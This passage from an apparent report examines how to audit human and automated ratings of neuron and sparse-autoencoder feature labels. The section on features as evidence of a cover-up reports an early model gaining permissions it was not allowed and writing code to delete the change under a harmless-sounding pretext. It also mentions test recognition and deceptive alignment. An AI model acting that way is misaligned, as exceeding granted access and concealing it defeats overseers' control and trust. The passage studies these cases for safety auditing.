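where *r*ᵥᵥ is the correlation within passages (after subtracting each passage's average) and *r*ᵦ is the correlation between the passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is *η*² for the real activations and *η̂*² for the predictions. The first term gives credit for finding the right tokens, and the second for finding the right passages. On ordinary text, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from the first term.

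Developers can remove some cues when they build the items. Cutting passages at random points keeps the position of the peak from being a cue. For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from a random activating excerpt onto each non-activating one. Any rule that uses only the marks would then score 0.5 on average. Chen proved this but did not build or test such items.

### Repeating the score with other settings

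An automated score also depends on choices that have little to do with the unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores changed when the researchers varied one choice at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of examples, two explainers and three paraphrases of each interpretation. They also compared three autoencoder designs, since developers often use these scores to choose between designs. The features came from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 100 to 270 features per condition. The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

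The table gives each choice's share of the variance, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly contain the concept in its interpretation.

| Score | Text | Draw of examples | Explainer | Paraphrase | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
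| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

The design of the autoencoder mattered much less than the other choices combined. A developer who compares its score with one from another paper may therefore be comparing two sets of settings. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores.)

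The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out differences between the features themselves. The intraclass correlation (ICC) includes those differences. When only the wording of the interpretation changed, the ICC for simulation and detection scores was high, at 0.82 or above in both models. When only the draw of examples changed, it was between −0.05 and 0.18. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical interpretations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

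Rankings changed too. With a new draw, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. With a paraphrased interpretation, about nine of the top ten by detection stayed the same. When the explainer changed, only one of Pythia's top ten by detection remained in the top ten, even though the ICC was 0.75. An auditor who wants to rely on the best features should therefore compare the lists as well as ask for the ICC.

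Other studies might find less instability, because the five draws in this one probably differed systematically. Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and Apertus's were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If the draws were independent, averages over more than 150 features should vary by only about 0.02, and the two models' averages would not be expected to rise and fall together. The program may have caused these shifts by picking examples of the same ranks for every feature. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shifts would raise Pythia's ICC from −0.02 to only about 0.12. The features' scores would still be unreliable, but the 50% share attributed to the draw may be too high for other pipelines.

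The simulation instructions printed in the paper also specify one number per passage instead of one per token. If the team calculated the scores that way, each score is based on few predictions and would be noisier than usual. Fuzzing scores averaged about 0.55 for Pythia and 0.52 for Apertus, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little real variation for a reliable score to detect. The study is therefore weak evidence against fuzzing that works better than it did here.

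The paper recommends repeating the evaluation with several random draws. It suggests caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Repeating the evaluation requires few resources and no access to the developer's training process. Scores that change between collections of text need more careful interpretation, because a feature for programming code may really be easier to predict on code than on Wikipedia.

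### Scoring a network that has learned nothing

An interpretation can be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. One copy was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write interpretations and score them by fuzzing.

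In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores were further apart in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that automated scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. A random baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another model.

A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find that vector and produce a feature that fires on, say, the word "round". The label "the word 'round'" would then be correct and deserve a high score. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so that repeated words no longer shared a vector. Scores fell almost to chance. The drop also counts against the idea that the scorer was mainly following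 the marks, because any cues in the marks should have been present in those items too.

The random networks' features did differ in one respect. Let *p*ₜ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token *t*. The entropy of the feature is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later features represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. But the run with random input vectors also had high entropy, so entropy can't identify abstract concepts by itself. An auditor can use entropy alongside the score to see how many passing features detect only one word.

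If a developer claims only that a feature fires on "round", finding a similar feature in a random network doesn't undermine the claim. But if the developer claims that 80% of features are interpretable and that people therefore understand what the model has learned, an auditor should ask what percentage are interpretable in a randomised copy of the model. If it is 75%, the 80% figure is weak evidence of what training added.

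### Whether high scores predict usefulness

Many developers want to use features to steer a model, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) tested whether autoencoders with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model predicted which passages activate a feature.

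For steering, another model gave the resulting text three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

The team compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means that in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the better interpretability score was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The link was stronger (τ = 0.54) among autoencoders with about 50 features active at once. Among those with about 520, τ was negative but not significantly different from zero.

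Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores at least doubled for all three models, although the team kept the best of several subsets for each autoencoder, which probably inflates the gain. They also report that interpretability no longer correlated with steering after selection (τ = −0.069), but they calculated this from the percentage improvement in steering score rather than the score after selection. Autoencoders with low initial scores have more room for large percentage improvements, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features for steering.

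The study scored whole autoencoders, so its results don't show whether a particular high-scoring feature will steer well. It also doesn't cover monitoring, where a feature has to detect a concept but need not affect the output. In either case, the auditor should test the feature on the task it is meant for.

### Using the same checks on human ratings

Colin and colleagues measured a 60% baseline for forced-choice raters, which is already a human version of the explanation-free rule. Researchers who ask people to judge marked excerpts should also check what a rule based on the marks would score. This is especially important if raters learn after each answer whether they were right, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, because they could pick up a cue without noticing.

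A shuffled control works whenever people predict activations from a written label. Some raters receive another unit's label, and their accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, those raters are getting the answers from something other than the label.

Studies with human raters have also varied some settings, such as how strongly the query images activate the unit. To check the ranking of particular units, an auditor would have to show new raters new images for the same units and compare the two rankings.

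For the random-network check, an auditor could mix units from a randomised copy of the network with the real ones without telling raters which are which. Unlike the decoys described earlier, a unit from a random network may have a clear theme, so a rater who passes it has not necessarily made a mistake. The pass rate for these units would show how often units in an untrained network look interpretable. Heap and colleagues used a language model for scoring, so their results do not show whether people would rate the trained and random networks as similarly interpretable.

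Wang and colleagues' interpretability scores were automated too, so human ratings might predict steering better or worse than those scores did. An auditor could test this on a few dozen features by having people rate each one, steering the model with it, and comparing the ratings with the steering results.

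## Deciding what weight an audit can give the ratings

Researchers and developers already use labelled units as evidence about particular models. They have rarely tested the labels as thoroughly as an auditor would want, but some of their conclusions depend much less on the labels than others.

### Face neurons in image networks

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) includes an early audit of this kind. The team tested whether image networks still learn to detect faces when every face in their training photographs is blurred to protect privacy. They used MILAN, their program for describing a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most. They had trained MILAN on 60,000 descriptions written by crowdworkers, three for each of about 20,000 units.

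The team ran MILAN on 12 networks trained on blurred images and on similar networks trained on unblurred ones, then inspected every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They reported 213 face neurons in the networks trained on unblurred images and 142 in those trained on blurred images. Several neurons in the latter group seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The team concluded that blurring does not prevent networks from learning such detectors.

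A few correct labels are enough to support that conclusion. Inspection was a suitable check, because it can catch neurons that MILAN wrongly described as face neurons, though it can't catch face neurons that MILAN described in other words. MILAN sometimes gave inaccurate descriptions, such as "athletes" for a neuron that a person had labelled "the crowd". The size of the drop from 213 to 142 is less certain, because MILAN may have missed a different share of face neurons in each group. The audit also did not test whether the networks use these neurons to classify images.

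The human descriptions behind MILAN varied a good deal. The team used BERTScore to compare descriptions of the same unit. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average scores for the seven networks ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, though some of the variation may be only in wording. *CoSy* (2024) says that MILAN's dependence on this one set of descriptions limits its use on other tasks. For example, an auditor of a network that reads medical scans would probably need new descriptions from people who understand scans.

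### Features as evidence of a cover-up

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools the company tried in its safety assessment. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes their use on a larger scale.

The company started from a list of concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for each. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

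A wrong label does limited harm in this process, because a person reads the transcript before drawing a conclusion. The labels carried more weight when Anthropic interpreted what the model was doing. In one session, an early version of the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have by adding code to a configuration file, and it wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. Features labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment fired at this point, and Anthropic classified the episode as a cover-up. The transcript partly supports this, since the model called its own approach "sneaky", but the labels were an important reason for rejecting the harmless explanation.

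Anthropic also drew a conclusion from features that did not fire. In another session, the model wrote a database query that was too broad and saw an answer it had been told not to look up. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the mistake was genuine. That inference is sound only if the features reliably fire when the model breaks such a rule on purpose. Anthropic's account of these sessions does not include how often the features fire in such cases, or any measure of how much people agreed on the labels.

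The company had a second source of evidence, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details. The tool and the features also describe activations from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### Changing the unit

Templeton and colleagues set two requirements for a feature's label. The first is that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. The second, which only an experiment can test, is that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

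*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes such an experiment. The team trained an image classifier on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images, so that the network would learn to rely on the writing. The network classified 69.9% of test images correctly without misleading text, and 58.8% when the team wrote random class names on them. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text. Deleting 13 of those raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while choosing units in the same way but without MILAN's descriptions raised it by less than 1 point. The team used misleading images to decide how many units to delete, and when they decided without such images, the gain was 3.1 points.

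The comparison with other neurons is essential because deleting or amplifying almost any part of a network can change its output. The result supports the 300 text labels as a group but does not confirm any individual label.

An experiment like this also needs a prediction that can fail. Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. The model searched less and refused more often, although one might expect more searching from the label. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

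After seeing the results, the company proposed an explanation: the feature represents both the risky action and a negative view of it. This may be right, but no result can count against a label that is compatible with both more and less risky behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask developers to write down the change they expect and the strengths they will test before they run the experiment.

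### Testing GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both what activates a neuron and what the neuron does. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of those labels, the top 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random.

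For what they call the observational mode, they used GPT-3.5 to build two sets of sentences for each neuron. Every sentence in the first set contained a word or phrase that fitted the label, and every sentence in the second contained something that activated the neuron. When they checked the sentences by hand, they found over 95% valid.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels fitted 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire (recall). The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. The labels contained information, but anyone who relied on them would often be wrong.

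The test counted any activation above zero as firing, which made it demanding for labels that GPT-4 had written from strong activations. Within this top group, the simulation scores did not identify the better labels (their correlation with F1 was −0.1), but the scores were too similar to provide much evidence about the full range.

Huang and colleagues also used a small trained classifier to combine several neurons. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for neurons chosen by their labels and 0.29 for random ones. With 16 neurons, F1 was 0.73 for those chosen by label and 0.69 for random ones. A developer who reports that a group of labelled features detects a concept well should therefore show that a random group of the same size does much worse.

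The intervention mode tests whether neurons carry the concept the model needs for a task. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher records a neuron's activation on the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron did not carry the year in a way that affected this task. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs that give the predicted answer.

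Similar tests covered labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which make up about 27% of all the GPT-4 labels. For each concept, the tests changed the neurons whose labels had the highest scores, from the top 1% up to all of them. On most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons. Choosing neurons by their labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept.

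The correlation method's success shows that the tasks could detect neurons that affect the output, although the method had an advantage because it chose neurons by their activations on the test inputs. However, the useful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and newer explainers or sparse autoencoder features might do much better, so an auditor should not apply the 64% and 50% figures to a new study. The auditor can instead run the same two tests on that study.

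### When the two tests disagree

A label can describe a unit's inputs correctly and still be wrong about its effect, or the reverse:

| Does the label fit the inputs? | What happens when the unit changes? | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The predicted change | Good evidence for the label on the tested task |
| Yes | No more than with random units | The unit may work as a monitor, but there is no evidence that the model uses it |
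| Yes | Some other change | The label leaves out part of what the unit does |
| No | The predicted change | The label describes the unit's effect, and the unit is a poor monitor |

A concept may still matter to a model's behaviour when changing one unit associated with it has no effect, because other units may carry the same information. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, changing every neuron in a layer affected all the tasks. An auditor who finds no effect from one unit should try groups of related units before concluding anything about the model.

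The experiment should also test the version of the model that people will use. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed later in training, and it ran many of its published analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview.

### Who chose the units and who rated them

The people who produced the evidence in these cases usually had a stake in it. MILAN's creators inspected their own program's output. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview and its autoencoder, chose the concepts to look for, and selected the sessions to publish. Templeton and colleagues used another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well text matched the labels of four features. They acknowledge choosing features with straightforward interpretations, which are not representative of the rest.

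People who build a system often know it best, so an auditor should not dismiss their ratings. Outside raters are only a partial safeguard. If they have no access to the model, they depend on pages that the developer prepares. The developer can include misleading visualisations of what a unit responds to, or show only unusually clear units. Honest raters will give those units high marks, and decoys can't reveal that the developer left out the others. Having the auditor select units at random is therefore worth more than using outside raters, if an audit can do only one.

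An auditor can arrange this without receiving the model's weights. The developer first fixes the model version, the list of units and the datasets. The auditor then draws units at random and supplies some inputs of their own, and the developer returns the activations. The auditor still has to trust those numbers, and should repeat some of the runs on the developer's premises.

### Can labelled components support assurance?

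Some researchers hope that people will eventually understand networks component by component, well enough to be confident that the networks are safe. The best argument for this is that testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of such recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of those turns the model did not mention it. When the company suppressed related directions inside an early version of the model, bad behaviour increased moderately. Testers could not have measured this from the model's answers alone.

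Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. They use the term "ambitious interpretability" for work towards a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. With that understanding, people could predict what a model would do on untested inputs and support the claim that it lacks some dangerous mechanism.

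The main objection is that this kind of assurance requires completeness, and current methods are far from it, as Paulo and Belrose found when they replaced a layer with written explanations. Ordinary language is also imprecise for describing a computation. Huang and colleagues note that more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and that "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. They suggest something more exact, such as a programming language.

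Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they treat the study of internal mechanisms as one method among many. They also describe a "pragmatic" approach that aims at specific safety tasks instead of complete understanding.

Much of this disagreement is about whether researchers can eventually shrink the unexplained part of a network until it no longer matters. For audits today, the sceptics have better evidence. Labelled units can direct an auditor to a problem or add to other evidence of one, but they can't show on their own that a model has no problems.

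### What a submitted study must report

An auditor should ask for all of the following:

- the exact claim and the population of units it covers, including the number of dead or excluded units
- who chose the units, by what method, and whether the developer fixed the pass mark beforehand
- the datasets, the number of inputs per unit, and the range of activation they come from
- the full instructions to raters, the possible answers and the time allowed
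- who the raters were, what stake they had, what they knew about the units, and the reasons for rejecting any of them
- every rater's separate verdict on every unit
- pass rates for decoys and for units from a randomised copy of the network
- the certified share with its margin of error, and the assumed error rates behind any correction
- recall and precision on new inputs for each label that the audit relies on
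- the predictions, strengths, controls and results of all interventions, including those that found nothing
- for automated scores, the models and settings, the score with shuffled explanations, and the score of the best rule that ignores the interpretation
- the model version, and whether the developer used the units' activations in training

The last item matters because training a model to keep a feature inactive might hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Anthropic reports that it never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

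### A worked verdict

Suppose a company wants to use a language model for customer support and submits a rating study of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has 120,000 features, of which 20,000 are dead. The company drew 400 live features at random, and three employees independently rated each one from its top 20 passages. A majority of the raters passed 280 of the 400 features and 9 of 60 decoy pages. The company claims that one feature represents passwords and can detect leaks, that 70% of features are interpretable, and that no feature represents deceiving the user.

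All three raters labelled one feature "passwords". The auditor collects 200 varied passages that contain passwords, and the feature fires on 120 of them, so recall is 60% (95% interval 53% to 67%). The auditor also draws 200 random passages on which the feature fires, and 150 contain a password, so precision is 75% (69% to 80%). A monitor based on this feature would miss about 40% of passwords, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false.

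When the feature is turned off, the model repeats a password in 27% of test conversations, down from 30%. Turning off random features of similar strength changes the share by up to 4 points, so the experiment provides no evidence that this feature controls the behaviour. The auditor accepts that the feature often responds to passwords, but decides not to use it to detect leaks.

The 70% share has an interval of 65% to 74% from sampling error alone. Correcting for the decoys reduces the estimate to 65% of live features, with an interval of about 58% to 71%. This is 54% of all 120,000 features, including the dead ones. If the decoys are a fair test of the raters' leniency, the auditor can accept that roughly 65% of live features have top activations with a common theme.

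"Interpretable" suggests more than that, so the auditor takes a random 50 of the 280 features that the raters passed and tests their labels on new inputs. A label passes if its precision and recall are both at least 70%, a threshold the auditor set in advance. Thirty labels pass, so an estimated 60% of the features that the raters passed meet the threshold. That is about 42% of live features, with a margin of about 10 points. For the stronger claim, the auditor certifies 42% of live features and rejects the figure of 70%.

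The study provides almost no support for the claim that no feature represents deception. The raters found no such feature among 400, but even if they would always recognise one, about 750 of the 100,000 live features could still represent deception.

The auditor then writes 300 pairs of conversations that differ mainly in whether the assistant deceives the user. One feature fires in 240 of the deceptive conversations and 30 of the honest ones, and does about as well on a new set of pairs. The company's claim is probably false, but this doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. A model trained on a large amount of human writing may well have a feature for deception even if it never deceives a user.

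The auditor therefore asks the company to drop the claim and instead report how often this feature fires when the model answers customers, and what people find when they read those conversations. If the feature rarely fires, that will be only limited reassurance, because it missed 60 of the 300 deceptive conversations in the auditor's test.
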